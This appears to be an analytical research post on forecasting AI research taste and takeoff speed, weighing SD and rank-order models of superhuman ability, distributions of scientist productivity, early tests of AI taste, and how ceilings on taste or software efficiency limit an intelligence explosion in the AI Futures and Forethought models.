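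A commenter objected that benchmark curves have this shape by design. Nobody publishes a test that AIs have already mastered, and designers make tests hard enough that AIs will not master them too quickly. The S-shape comes from the limits at 0% and 100%. The contributor replied that the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide on a logarithmic scale but lopsided on a linear one, so the logarithmic scale gives a simpler description. That is a good reason to plot scores against log E, but it does not address how designers choose difficulty. If they aim each new test slightly above the current best models, the similar widths may reflect that practice as well as a property of AI.

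Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Item Response Scaling Laws* because they use the same questions at every scale. They analysed 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The models answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions from 10 benchmarks. Truong and colleagues estimated each model's ability θ from the probability it gave to the correct answers, and found that θ rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

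They also divided each benchmark into easy and hard halves and estimated ability from the easy half alone. These estimates, together with the known difficulty of the hard questions, accurately predicted how performance on the hard half would improve with scale. The method failed to find a trend on three benchmarks whose questions were all about equally difficult.

The result supports a straight line over several OOMs of actual compute, but the models were far smaller than today's frontier models. The study also included no people, so it cannot show how many human SDs one unit of θ equals. Like Ho and colleagues' score, θ depends on the choice of S-curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) replaces ability in the formula with the logarithm of model size, because an earlier curve for benchmark scores had almost the same form. Linearity is therefore an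 assumption of that model.

IQ scores from item response theory and IQ scores from ranking people on a bell curve agree between about 70 and 145, or from 2 SDs below average to 3 above. Too few people fall outside that range to compare the two scales there, so the argument does not establish what 6 or 9 SDs would mean.

### Standard deviations against rank order

Greenblatt also considered measuring AIs against people by their rank in a profession. In his rank-order model, each OOM improves an AI's rank 20-fold, so the 1,000th best software engineer would become the 50th best. Once an AI is the best on Earth, he imagines ranking it against the populations of many Earths. An AI one in a million beyond the best human would be as good as the best person from a million Earths.

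The two models differ in how quickly better people become rarer as x, the number of OOMs gained, increases. The fraction of people who are better than the AI is

- 10^(−ax) in the rank-order model, where a is about 1.3 because 10^1.3 is 20;
- roughly 10^(−(ax)²) in the SD model, where a is about 0.56 if each OOM adds 1.2 SDs and x starts at the median.

The square in the second formula comes from the bell curve, whose tails thin out faster the further you get from the mean. Going from 3 to 4 SDs improves a person's rank by a factor of about 40, while going from 6 to 7 improves it by a factor of almost 800.

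Greenblatt's median forecast is that AI companies will gain about 6 OOMs of effective compute from better software in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. He expects the AIs to start that year at about the level of the 100th best person in a typical research field. The table applies both models to a field of 2 million people. "Earths" is the number of Earths you would have to search, on average, to find one person as good as the AI.

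| OOMs gained | Rank order: SDs above median | Rank order: Earths | SD model: SDs above median | SD model: Earths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | less than 1 | 3.9 | less than 1 |
| 1 | 4.6 | less than 1 | 5.1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4 | 6.3 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 80 | 7.5 | 15 million |
| 6 | 7.1 | 640,000 | 11.1 | about 10^22 |

In the rank-order model, the first OOM adds 0.67 SDs and the sixth adds 0.43. Each OOM improves the rank by the same factor, but each further SD requires a larger improvement in rank. If this model were right, r would fall as AIs improved, and the taste curve would be subexponential even without a ceiling. Under the AI Futures Model's December formula for the value of an SD, the 6 OOMs would multiply taste by about 4, compared with 21 in the SD model.

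Greenblatt prefers the SD model above the human range because of Go. He guesses that the best Go program one could train today with 10^25 FLOP would have 3 to 8 OOMs more effective compute than the first AI to beat the best human. He is confident that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Rank order predicts that 3 OOMs would make it only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths, and that it would need 7 OOMs to match the best from a billion. Unless the gap is near the top of his range, rank order underestimates progress.

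The argument depends on a judgement about hypothetical people. It is also based on a game with fixed rules, in which a program can generate unlimited practice by playing itself, so other fields may not follow the same curve. Within the top of the human range, Greenblatt thinks rank order may be more accurate, because AIs have historically taken longer to pass through that range than the SD model predicts. His view therefore implies a smaller r near the best humans and a larger one beyond them.

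### Six SDs above the human range

In the SD model, 6 OOMs add 7.2 SDs, so an AI that starts 1 SD below the best person in its field ends up about 6 SDs above that person. The best person in a field of 2 million is about 5 SDs above the median, which puts the AI about 11 SDs above the median. Greenblatt suggests picturing the gap between the median professional and the best one, then adding that gap again above the best one, plus another SD.

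Greenblatt guesses that human variation ends at 7 to 9 SDs, at least without aggressive genetic engineering, in which case the 10^22 Earths in the table would not contain anyone that good. The figure makes sense only as an extrapolation of whatever makes some people better than others. It doesn't measure how useful 6 more SDs would be, and he thinks they might add little in some fields.

He also reached a similar figure without using effective compute. Suppose AIs take 2 years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap he puts at about 3 SDs. If automated research then makes 5 years of progress in one year, AIs should cross 2.5 more such gaps, or 7.5 SDs. But AI will probably already have been speeding up research during those 2 years. If AIs instead crossed the gap in one year at triple the normal pace, the gap would represent 3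 years of normal progress, and the next 5 years' worth would bring only 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs. This method avoids having to measure E, but it still assumes that progress above the human range continues at the rate seen within it.

### Uneven skills

All of these estimates place an AI at a single point on a human scale. People's abilities tend to be correlated, so someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space. AIs often solve the chemistry problem but get the common-sense question wrong.

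The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem when it added people to the capability score. It had to remove eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AIs, such as visual puzzles, because with them included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. The average human's scores came mostly from common-sense tests, which rank as difficult on the scale because AIs had struggled with them, while the skilled groups had mostly taken hard scientific tests.

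A later version of the scale, from August 2026, rates four skills separately, and the same AIs land at very different levels depending on the skill. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models were above every group of humans, including committees of experts, although the tests mostly reward broad recall. On long practical tasks, they were only reaching the level of skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average human but not the experts.

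The disagreement extends to individual questions. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews studies in which strong language models reach the 95th to 99th percentile of US students on national mathematics and reading tests. The models preserve much of the human ranking of questions by difficulty on some tests but far less on others. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were for people.

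Uneven skills affect both the size of r and the shape of the curve. Suppose two skills each improve by 2 SDs per OOM, but AIs pass the human median in one of them 3 OOMs before the other. A test that requires both skills will show almost no progress while the weaker one is far below human level, then rapid progress as it catches up, whereas a test that averages them will show a long, slow climb. Neither test would show the steady rate at which each skill improves, and an apparent bend could come from the mix of skills alone.

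The mix of abilities behind research taste is uncertain. Choosing a good experiment may draw on knowledge of the literature, where AIs are already far ahead of most people, and on judgement about unfamiliar problems, where it is much less clear how they compare. The AI Futures Model takes its r for taste from other measures, so the estimate depends on which of them taste most resembles.

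## From standard deviations to the value of research choices

Even if each OOM of effective compute moves an AI up the human scale by the same number of SDs, research taste is exponential in OOMs only if each SD also multiplies the value of research by the same factor. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model sets this factor at 1.53.

The most direct evidence is the 12-person survey that Lifland cited in his reply to Kwa. He divided the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile of researchers and the top researcher by the gain per SD between the median and the top researcher. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the top researcher is the best of 100. The size of the group matters because the best of 1,000 people is about 3.1 SDs above the median, compared with 2.3 for the best of 100.

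A ratio of 1 means that taste rises as steeply in the upper part of the human range as over the whole range, so an SD is worth as much to an excellent researcher as to an average one. An exponential requires a ratio of 1 if "taste per SD" refers to the logarithm of taste. If it refers to the plain difference in T, an exact exponential would give a ratio of about 1.25, and a ratio of 1 would suggest a straight line. Lifland presumably used logarithms, since he offered the result as support for an exponential.

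With only 12 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest, even if the 12 people were a random sample. Small errors in the ratio also cause large errors in T outside the human range. If the logarithm of T follows a parabola instead of a straight line, and T is still 3.7 at 3.1 SDs, a ratio of 1.01 gives a T of about 53 at 9 SDs and a ratio of 0.95 gives about 19, compared with 45 for the straight line. The answers are also people's impressions of other researchers, and nobody has met a researcher at 9 SDs.

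### How unequal scientists are

The exponential assumption also implies that output is lognormally distributed across researchers, because an SD measures rank on a bell curve and each SD is assumed to multiply output by the same factor. If output has a heavier tail than a lognormal, each SD near the top multiplies it by a larger factor than the one before.

Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, measured productivity by publications and found that some scientists were at least fifty times as productive as others. People differ far less in how fast they can run a mile. Shockley preferred to work with the logarithm of the publication rate. According to the blog The Incidental Economist, he thought success in publishing depended on at least eight factors. If such factors multiply, a scientist who is 50% better than another on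 each of the eight is about 26 times as productive.

Recent data also favour a lognormal. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) examines highly productive researchers whose publication counts vary by more than a factor of 100. A lognormal fits the counts much better than a power law, although some earlier studies found deviations from a lognormal among the most productive people.

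Other data have heavier tails. *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* lists studies in fields from physics to psychology, most of which fitted power laws with exponents from about 1 to more than 3. The oldest such result is Lotka's law, under which the number of scientists with n papers is 1/n² of the number with one paper. The share of scientists with at least n papers then falls roughly as 1/n, so the 10th most prolific scientist has about ten times as many papers as the 100th. Output would be superexponential in SDs, since moving from 1 to 2 SDs would multiply it by about 7 and moving from 3 to 4 by about 40.

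Zener (1970) argued for a curve that bends the other way. He modeled success as a product of several factors, each with an upper limit, and reported that this model fitted the publication rates of 1,539 clinical chemists, while the lognormal and Pareto (power-law) distributions did not. If every factor has a limit, so does the product, and each SD near the limit adds less than the one before.

The spread in output is also much wider than the spread in taste that the AI Futures Model assumes. *High research productivity in vertically undifferentiated higher education systems* cites a finding that about 6% of publishing scientists produce half of all papers. If output is lognormal, that share implies that each SD multiplies output by 4.7. Output also depends on time, funding, collaborators and length of career. If these are independent of taste, and each SD of taste multiplies output by 1.53,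 taste explains only about 7% of the variance in the logarithm of output. A sum of many independent effects tends towards a bell curve whatever the shape of each one, so output could be lognormal even if taste is not.

A measure of value per project would be closer to T, and the Q-model provides one. Sinatra and colleagues introduced it to explain why some scientists repeatedly write highly cited papers. It treats a paper's citations in its first ten years as the product of a luck factor, p, and a personal factor, Q, which stays the same throughout a scientist's career. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra extended the model to books, films and music in *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019). The estimates of Q in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) follow a lognormal distribution, as the AI Futures Model assumes T does. But the estimation method already assumes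 a lognormal, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Researchers also dispute whether Q measures skill. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020) rejects the idea that Q is talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) describes how researchers traced misprints from one reference list to another and concluded that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A model in which scientists cite at random and copy citations from one another reproduces the skewed distribution of citations without any differences in quality. Unlike Q, this model doesn't explain why the same people keep writing highly cited papers. But a scientist's fame also carries over from one paper to the next, so a high Q could reflect fame, skill or both.

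Pay is an even less reliable guide to differences in research taste. Star researchers at leading AI companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) argues that a small advantage in skill could produce a gap that large. A single researcher's idea can reach every user of a model, and a company with compute for only a few experiments cannot replace one excellent researcher with two good ones. In Epoch's example, a company can run ten large experiments. The star learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. The star might earn many times as much, even though the star's taste is only 1.5 times as good.

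### Choosing the best of n ideas

These data don't explain why an SD of taste should be worth a constant factor. One possible mechanism is selection, in which a researcher with better taste in effect considers more candidate experiments and runs the best of them. In an early takeoff simulation that Lifland worked on, a team with taste T drew T experiments at random and ran the one with the largest efficiency gain relative to the working time it needed.

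The benefit depends on how the values of the candidates are distributed. The best of n candidates usually lies near the value that only one candidate in n exceeds, which gives a simple formula in each of two cases:

- If values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, the share of candidates above v shrinks roughly as exp(−v²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives v ≈ √(2 ln n).
- If values follow a Pareto law with exponent α and a minimum of 1, the share above v is v^(−α). Setting this equal to 1/n gives v = n^(1/α).

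For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, the first formula gives 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. The true averages are lower, at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2, but both series rise by less with each tenfold increase in candidates. With α = 2, the second formula gives 3.2, 10 and 32, so each tenfold increase multiplies the value of the best candidate by the same factor.

To relate this to the SD scale, suppose the median researcher considers one candidate, the top researcher (at 3.1 SDs) considers 10, and the number keeps rising by the same factor with each SD. An AI at 9.3 SDs, the model's threshold for a Superintelligent AI Researcher, then chooses from 1,000. The table gives the average value of the best candidate relative to one picked at random. In each column, the spread of idea values is chosen so that the top researcher's T equals 3.7.

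| SDs above median | Candidates | Bell curve | Lognormal | Pareto (α ≈ 1.6) | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.1 | 10 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 100 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 15 | 14 |
| 9.3 | 1,000 | 6.7 | 20 | 62 | 51 |

All the columns agree on the median and top human researchers, but they differ by a factor of nine at 9.3 SDs. The value of an additional SD shrinks under every distribution except the Pareto, gradually with the lognormal and almost immediately with the bell curve. Under this mechanism, whether taste is exponential in SDs depends on the distribution of ideas, even if there is no limit on how many ideas an AI can consider.

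The bell curve is the least plausible of the three, because it can match the top researcher's 3.7 only if more than a quarter of ideas have negative value. The AI researcher Jason Wei also gives a reason to expect a heavy tail. In *AI research is a max-performance domain*, he argues that a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years.

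Citations are a large source of data on the value of individual ideas, but they do not settle whether that value follows a lognormal or a Pareto distribution. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* finds that the impact of papers is lognormal. The physicist Sidney Redner found that citations to about 800,000 papers approximately follow an inverse-cubic law, which corresponds to a Pareto tail with α = 2, but that citations to 110 years of papers in the *Physical Review* journals follow a lognormal. The two distributions are hard to tell apart over a limited range, yet in the table the Pareto figure is already 50% larger than the lognormal one at 6.2 SDs.

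The calculation also assumes that a researcher always recognises the best candidate and that taste consists only of choosing experiments. *You can't skip exploration* separates the quality of the experiments a researcher chooses from how much the researcher learns from each one. The AI Futures Model includes both in T, but the number of candidates affects only the quality of the chosen experiments.

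*Research is exploration* treats taste as a stock of rules of thumb that researchers build up by seeing experiments succeed and fail. These rules become less useful as research moves into areas where they no longer apply. The essay also tentatively suggests that thinking longer about the next experiment helps less and less until new results come in. If this is right, an AI's taste depends partly on how many experiments it has learned from, and an AI with more effective compute but the same experiments might gain less than T = exp(sz) predicts.

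Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that returns are heavy-tailed within the human range. He argues that the best research scientist at an AI company gets much more progress than the median one from a given amount of compute, so one should not expect returns to diminish immediately above the best human. But he also warns that 6 SDs beyond the best human is a longer extrapolation than the whole range of human variation. He considers it plausible that diminishing returns "bite hard only a bit beyond the human range", even if they do not appear in the human data. The lognormal column has a mild version of these diminishing returns. Its first 3.1 SDs multiply T by 3.7, the next 3.1 by 2.6 and the last 3.1 by 2.1.

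### Tests of AI taste

Tests of AI taste are recent, and they suggest that AIs have not yet passed through the human range, so forecasters probably cannot check the curve directly yet.

The most careful study covers AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. Guessing would score 50%. Baig et al. estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the rest were close to chance.

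To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% when the researchers had discussed the proposals and the one supplying the label was strongly confident. The two proposals in each of the final 92 pairs also had to differ by at least two points. The human score of 77% therefore comes from pairs where at least one expert found the choice clear.

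The low initial agreement also suggests that the survey of 12 people is imprecise. Some disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, but 23% came from different expectations about what would work and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. If experts often disagree about which of two ordinary proposals is better, their estimates of how much better the top researcher's ideas are must be rough.

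The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is uncertain too. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models put too much weight on how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised models' scores on these pairs by 17 points, so part of the shortfall is correctable. Fable 5's score also rose with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum.

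If idea values and errors of judgement are both normally distributed, these percentages determine how much of a perfect judge's gain someone gets from choosing among ideas. Someone who identifies the better of two random ideas 77% of the time gets 75% of that gain, however many candidates there are, while someone who does so 60% of the time gets 31%. The weaker judge would need about 30 candidates to do as well as the stronger one does with three. Both shares are probably too high for everyday research, because the pairs in the test are easier than random ones.

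TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses citations instead of human judges. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 that proposed better reinforcement learning methods for language models by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. Models then compared the papers in pairs, seeing only a summary of each core idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted the ranking about equally badly. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the real one. The developers were confident that the models' taste was not superhuman, but were reluctant to call it subhuman because no people had taken the test. If scientists copy most of their citations from other papers, even a researcher with excellent taste might score poorly.

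Models do better when they only have to choose the next step in an investigation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. This is fast improvement on a fixed set of decisions, but it does not show that the models have better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better.

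AIs have also done well at designing experiments when they can score the results. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, along with a measure of success. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and Anthropic still regards choosing problems as a human advantage.

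In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers drew the same distinction between research with results that are easy to verify and research without them. They expect models to improve much more at the easily verified kind, because AI companies can measure their progress and optimise for it. The AI Futures Model is about research that makes AI more capable, much of which is easy to verify, so a test of safety proposals may underestimate the taste that matters for that model.

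None of these tests comes with data on how widely scores vary among individual researchers, so none can place an AI on the SD scale. The 60% score suggests that the best AIs of mid-2026 were below the average experienced AI safety researcher. The results on next steps and scored problems are compatible with AIs being at or above the median in narrower tasks. In the simulations that Lifland and his colleagues selected in November, AI taste reaches the level of the median researcher by September 2026. Even if they are right, no AI has yet covered the 3.1 SDs between the median and the top researcher, and the assumption that each of those SDs is worth the same factor still depends entirely on evidence about people.

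## How a ceiling bends an exponential

Research taste cannot keep multiplying by 1.53 forever, even if every SD among human researchers is worth the same factor. Lifland thinks an exponential can still be a good approximation around the human range. Whether it can depends on how high the ceiling is and how the curve approaches it. A simple capped curve, used here as an illustration, is enough to work out the main results, but the model's own formula for taste limits may bend differently.

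### A capped exponential

Let U be the uncapped exponential, a·exp(kx), where x is the number of OOMs of effective compute and k is the growth rate. Let L be the ceiling. The capped curve is

C = U / (1 + U/L)

While U is a tiny fraction of L, the denominator is close to 1 and C stays close to U. Once U is many times L, C levels off just below L.

The growth rate is the slope of ln C against x. Taking logarithms gives ln C = ln U − ln(1 + U/L). The slope of ln U is k. The slope of ln(1 + U/L) is k·(U/L)/(1 + U/L), and everything after the k in that expression is equal to C/L. Subtracting one slope from the other gives

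growth rate of C = k(1 − C/L)

Growth slows by the fraction of the ceiling (L) that the AI has reached. An AI at a tenth of the ceiling improves at 90% of the uncapped rate, and one at half the ceiling improves at 50% of it. Capability (C) also falls below the uncapped exponential (U) by the same fraction, because C/U equals 1 − C/L. At a tenth of the ceiling, capability is 10% lower than the exponential predicts.

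The table applies this to taste. A ceiling of 37 is ten times the T of the top human researcher in the December 2025 parameters, and a ceiling of 370 is a hundred times. The last row is Kwa's example of a researcher 9 SDs above the median, with his rounded figure of 50.

| Uncapped taste (U) | Capped at 37 | Shortfall | Capped at 370 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median researcher) | 0.97 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.3% |
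| 3.7 (top researcher) | 3.4 | 9% | 3.7 | 1% |
| 13.7 (6.2 SDs) | 10 | 27% | 13 | 4% |
| 50 (about 9 SDs) | 21 | 57% | 44 | 12% |

The exponential is a good approximation while capability is a small fraction of the ceiling L, so it holds throughout the human range only if L is far above the best human's capability. To keep the error within 10% at the top researcher's level, L must be at least 33. For the same accuracy at Kwa's 9 SDs, L must be at least 450, about 120 times the top researcher's taste. Lifland's defence of the exponential requires only the lower ceiling, while forecasting how much a superintelligent researcher would achieve requires the higher one.

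How soon the bend arrives also depends on how fast taste grows. With the December value of m, 0.248, taste needs about 4 OOMs of effective compute to rise tenfold. An AI that passes the top researcher would reach half of a ceiling of 37 about 4 OOMs later, or after 2.4 years at 1.7 OOMs a year. With a ceiling of 370, it would take 8 OOMs. The bend is also gradual, with the growth rate falling from 90% to 10% of the uncapped rate over 7.7 OOMs.

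The early part of the bend is hard to see on a graph with a linear vertical axis. C is a logistic function of x, the same S-curve that describes benchmark scores, so its gain per OOM keeps increasing until C reaches half the ceiling. By that point the growth rate has already halved. If T climbed from 1 to 18 under a ceiling of 37, for example, each OOM would add more than the one before, even though the curve was subexponential from the start.

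### The shape of the cap

The table starts with a known exponential and caps it. Forecasters instead estimate T for the median researcher and the top researcher, then need a curve that passes through both points. If there is a ceiling, the underlying exponential must be steeper than one fitted directly to those points. With a ceiling of 37, for instance, it must quadruple over the 3.1 SDs between the two researchers for T to rise by a factor of 3.7.

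After this correction, the ceiling has almost no visible effect in human data. Halfway between the median and the top researcher, the plain exponential gives a T of 1.92 and the capped curve gives 1.95. They differ by less than 2%, and nobody can measure a researcher's taste that precisely.

The logistic cap is also only one way to approach a ceiling. Another common one is the Gompertz curve, which biologists use to describe the growth of tumours. Its growth rate is

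growth rate of C = c·ln(L/C)

where c is a constant. Each time C doubles, this rate falls by the same amount, however far away the ceiling is. A logistic curve therefore looks like an exponential until it gets close to L, while a Gompertz curve bends all the way up.

In the table below, every curve gives a T of 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for the top researcher.

| Curve | Ceiling | T at 1.55 SDs | T at 6.2 SDs | T at 9.3 SDs |
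|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | none | 1.92 | 14 | 51 |
| Logistic | 370 | 1.93 | 13 | 46 |
| Logistic | 37 | 1.95 | 11 | 24 |
| Gompertz | 370 | 2.00 | 10 | 23 |
| Gompertz | 37 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 15 |

At 9.3 SDs, the model's threshold for a Superintelligent AI Researcher, a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 370 gives about the same research taste as a logistic curve with a ceiling of 37. The shape of the curve matters as much here as a tenfold change in the ceiling, so a forecaster who knew the exact ceiling would still need to know the shape to predict the research taste of an AI at 9.3 SDs.

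A Gompertz curve also departs from the exponential within the human range. With a ceiling of 370, each SD multiplies taste by 1.61 near the median researcher but by only 1.45 near the top. For the ratio in the 12-person survey that Lifland cited, this Gompertz curve gives 0.95, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 37 gives 0.98, and a pure exponential gives 1. The survey's median for the best of 1,000 researchers was 1.01, which slightly favours the exponential, but 12 rough answers cannot reliably distinguish values this close.

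The AI Futures Model already contains one ceiling, in its formula for experiment throughput. If only coding labour (H) grows, throughput approaches a maximum very gradually. A 1% increase in H raises throughput by 1 − y^0.155 percent, where y is the fraction of the maximum already reached. At a tenth of the maximum, the gain is only 0.3%. The logistic cap is the same formula with ρ = −1 instead of −0.155, and it would give 0.9%. If taste approached its limit as gradually as throughput does, the exponential would describe even human researchers poorly.

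Raising a ceiling slightly can make a related curve bend upwards. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding tasks that AI can automate (f) follows an S-curve that would level off at 105%, so AI automates all coding at some finite level of effective compute (E). Kwa considers the 105% somewhat arbitrary, and his simpler model for METR sets the ceiling at 100%. If automated tasks take almost no time, the labour multiplier is 1/(1 − f), and its growth rate per unit of ln E is v·f·(1 − f/M)/(1 − f), where M is the ceiling and v is the speed of automation. When AI automates 99% of tasks, this rate is 0.99v with a ceiling of 100% and 5.7v with a ceiling of 105%.

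The multiplier is thus close to exponential in OOMs in Kwa's version and superexponential in the original. The AI Futures Project defends the higher ceiling, arguing that it is unrealistic for humans to always remain better at some important coding tasks, as a ceiling of exactly 100% would imply. It adds that the speed-up AI gives to coders, minus 1, is still roughly exponential while AI is far from automating everything.

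### When better taste speeds itself up

A ceiling matters more when AI improves itself, because the growth rate of taste then affects how fast the company progresses. Suppose a company stops adding compute and its experiment throughput stays constant, so that taste can improve only through software efficiency (S). The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(m − β), where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, because each improvement raises taste by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one, and slows without stopping if m is smaller. The developers call the accelerating case a "taste-only singularity".

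*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes each simulation by b = 2^(β/m − 1), the ratio of the time one doubling of taste takes to the time the previous doubling took. The median b is about 1.2, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before. Because one doubling of taste requires about four doublings of software efficiency, each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 5% longer than the one before.

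Without limits, b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The developers chose 0.7 for comparison because they had used it in their earlier takeoff model, which accompanied their April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Most of the difference between the two models comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI taste improves with effective compute.

Acceleration is more common in simulations where AI automates coding early. Among those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a b below 0.7, twice the overall share. Some parameters speed up progress both before and after coding is automated, and the developers also assumed that coding ability and taste tend to improve at related rates.

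In the formula, b cannot be less than 0.5, because β/m cannot be less than zero. The developers describe this as a limitation but point out that it still allows very fast takeoffs. At b = 0.5, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into twice the length of the first one. At b = 0.7, they would fit into 3.3 times that length. A model that accelerates this way must therefore contain a limit somewhere, or it predicts infinite capability on a particular date.

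### Where the acceleration ends

With a logistic ceiling, taste grows more slowly as it rises, and m becomes m(1 − C/L). Software progress accelerates only while this is greater than β, so the acceleration ends when

C/L = 1 − β/m

Substituting the formula for b gives C/L = log2(1/b). If each doubling of taste takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the *AI 2027* model, software progress is fastest when taste reaches 51% of its ceiling.

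The growth of taste peaks earlier than software progress does. It equals the growth rate of software efficiency multiplied by m(1 − C/L), and this multiplier is already falling while software progress accelerates. The derivative shows that taste grows fastest at exactly half the level where software progress does.

| b far below the ceiling | m/β | Taste growth peaks at | Software progress peaks at |
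|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 8% of L | 15% of L |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 16% of L | 32% of L |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 26% of L | 51% of L |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 37% of L | 74% of L |

A ceiling stops a mild acceleration much more easily than a strong one. The August 2026 estimates of two of the developers, Kokotajlo and Halstead, imply values of b of about 0.89 and 0.92, if both share Lifland's December β of 0.315. Kokotajlo puts the top researcher's taste at 4. With a ceiling of 40, software progress would stop accelerating at a T of about 6, and the growth of taste would have peaked before the AI matched the top researcher. With a ceiling of 400, software progress would keep accelerating until T reached about 64.

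A meaningful intelligence explosion in these cases therefore depends on the ceiling as well as on whether m exceeds β. The 38% figure counts every simulation that would accelerate without a ceiling. Some of these may have a b only just below 1, and with a low ceiling they would accelerate little or not at all once the AI passed the top researcher.

Progress continues after the acceleration ends, even when taste is at its ceiling, because the ceiling slows the growth of effective compute without limiting its size. If T and throughput are constant, the equation for software efficiency gives S growing as time to the power 1/β, or about the cube of time when β is 0.315. Each tenfold gain in S then takes about as long as all the progress before it.

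### A ceiling on software

Software efficiency must also have a limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this limit instead of a limit on taste. Its model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, keeps compute constant and assumes that better software supplies more research labour.

The central parameter is r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It plays the same role as m/β, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. The equivalent ratio in the December median of the AI Futures Model is 0.79.

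Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Software then follows a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of cumulative research. The acceleration ends when r reaches 1. By then, software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling, measured in OOMs, where r₀ is the starting value of r. With the median r₀ of 1.2, that is a sixth of the way.

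The logistic cap on taste gives an almost identical formula, C/L = 1 − β/m, but the fraction is of the ceiling itself, not of the distance to it in OOMs. For a ceiling 10 OOMs away, a sixth of the distance is 1.7 OOMs, while a sixth of the ceiling is reached after 9.2 OOMs. With the same returns to research, progress would therefore accelerate for more than five times as many OOMs under the logistic shape.

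The effect on speed is just as large. In Forethought's median case, the ceiling is 11 years of ordinary AI progress away. Forethought assumes that half of ordinary progress comes from software and that software doubles every three months, so the ceiling is 88 doublings away. If r starts at 1.2 and falls in a straight line, the pace of software progress rises by only about 30% before it starts to slow. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was within 1 OOM of the ceiling, the pace would have risen 16-fold by then.

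Forethought says its assumption about r "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall quickly while software is still far from the limit, perhaps because large improvements need huge experiments that a company with fixed compute cannot run. They might also stay close to their present value until software is within an OOM of the limit. The assumption also affects the starting value of r. Forethought expects r to fall before AI fully automates research, and it used the same straight-line decline to lower its estimate from 1.7 to 1.2.

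Across a range of parameter values, Forethought's simulations give a 57% chance that software alone produces at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years. Ten years of progress would require both a limit more than 10 OOMs away and returns that stay favourable until software is close to that limit. Forethought contrasts its results with the views of Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last more than one OOM.

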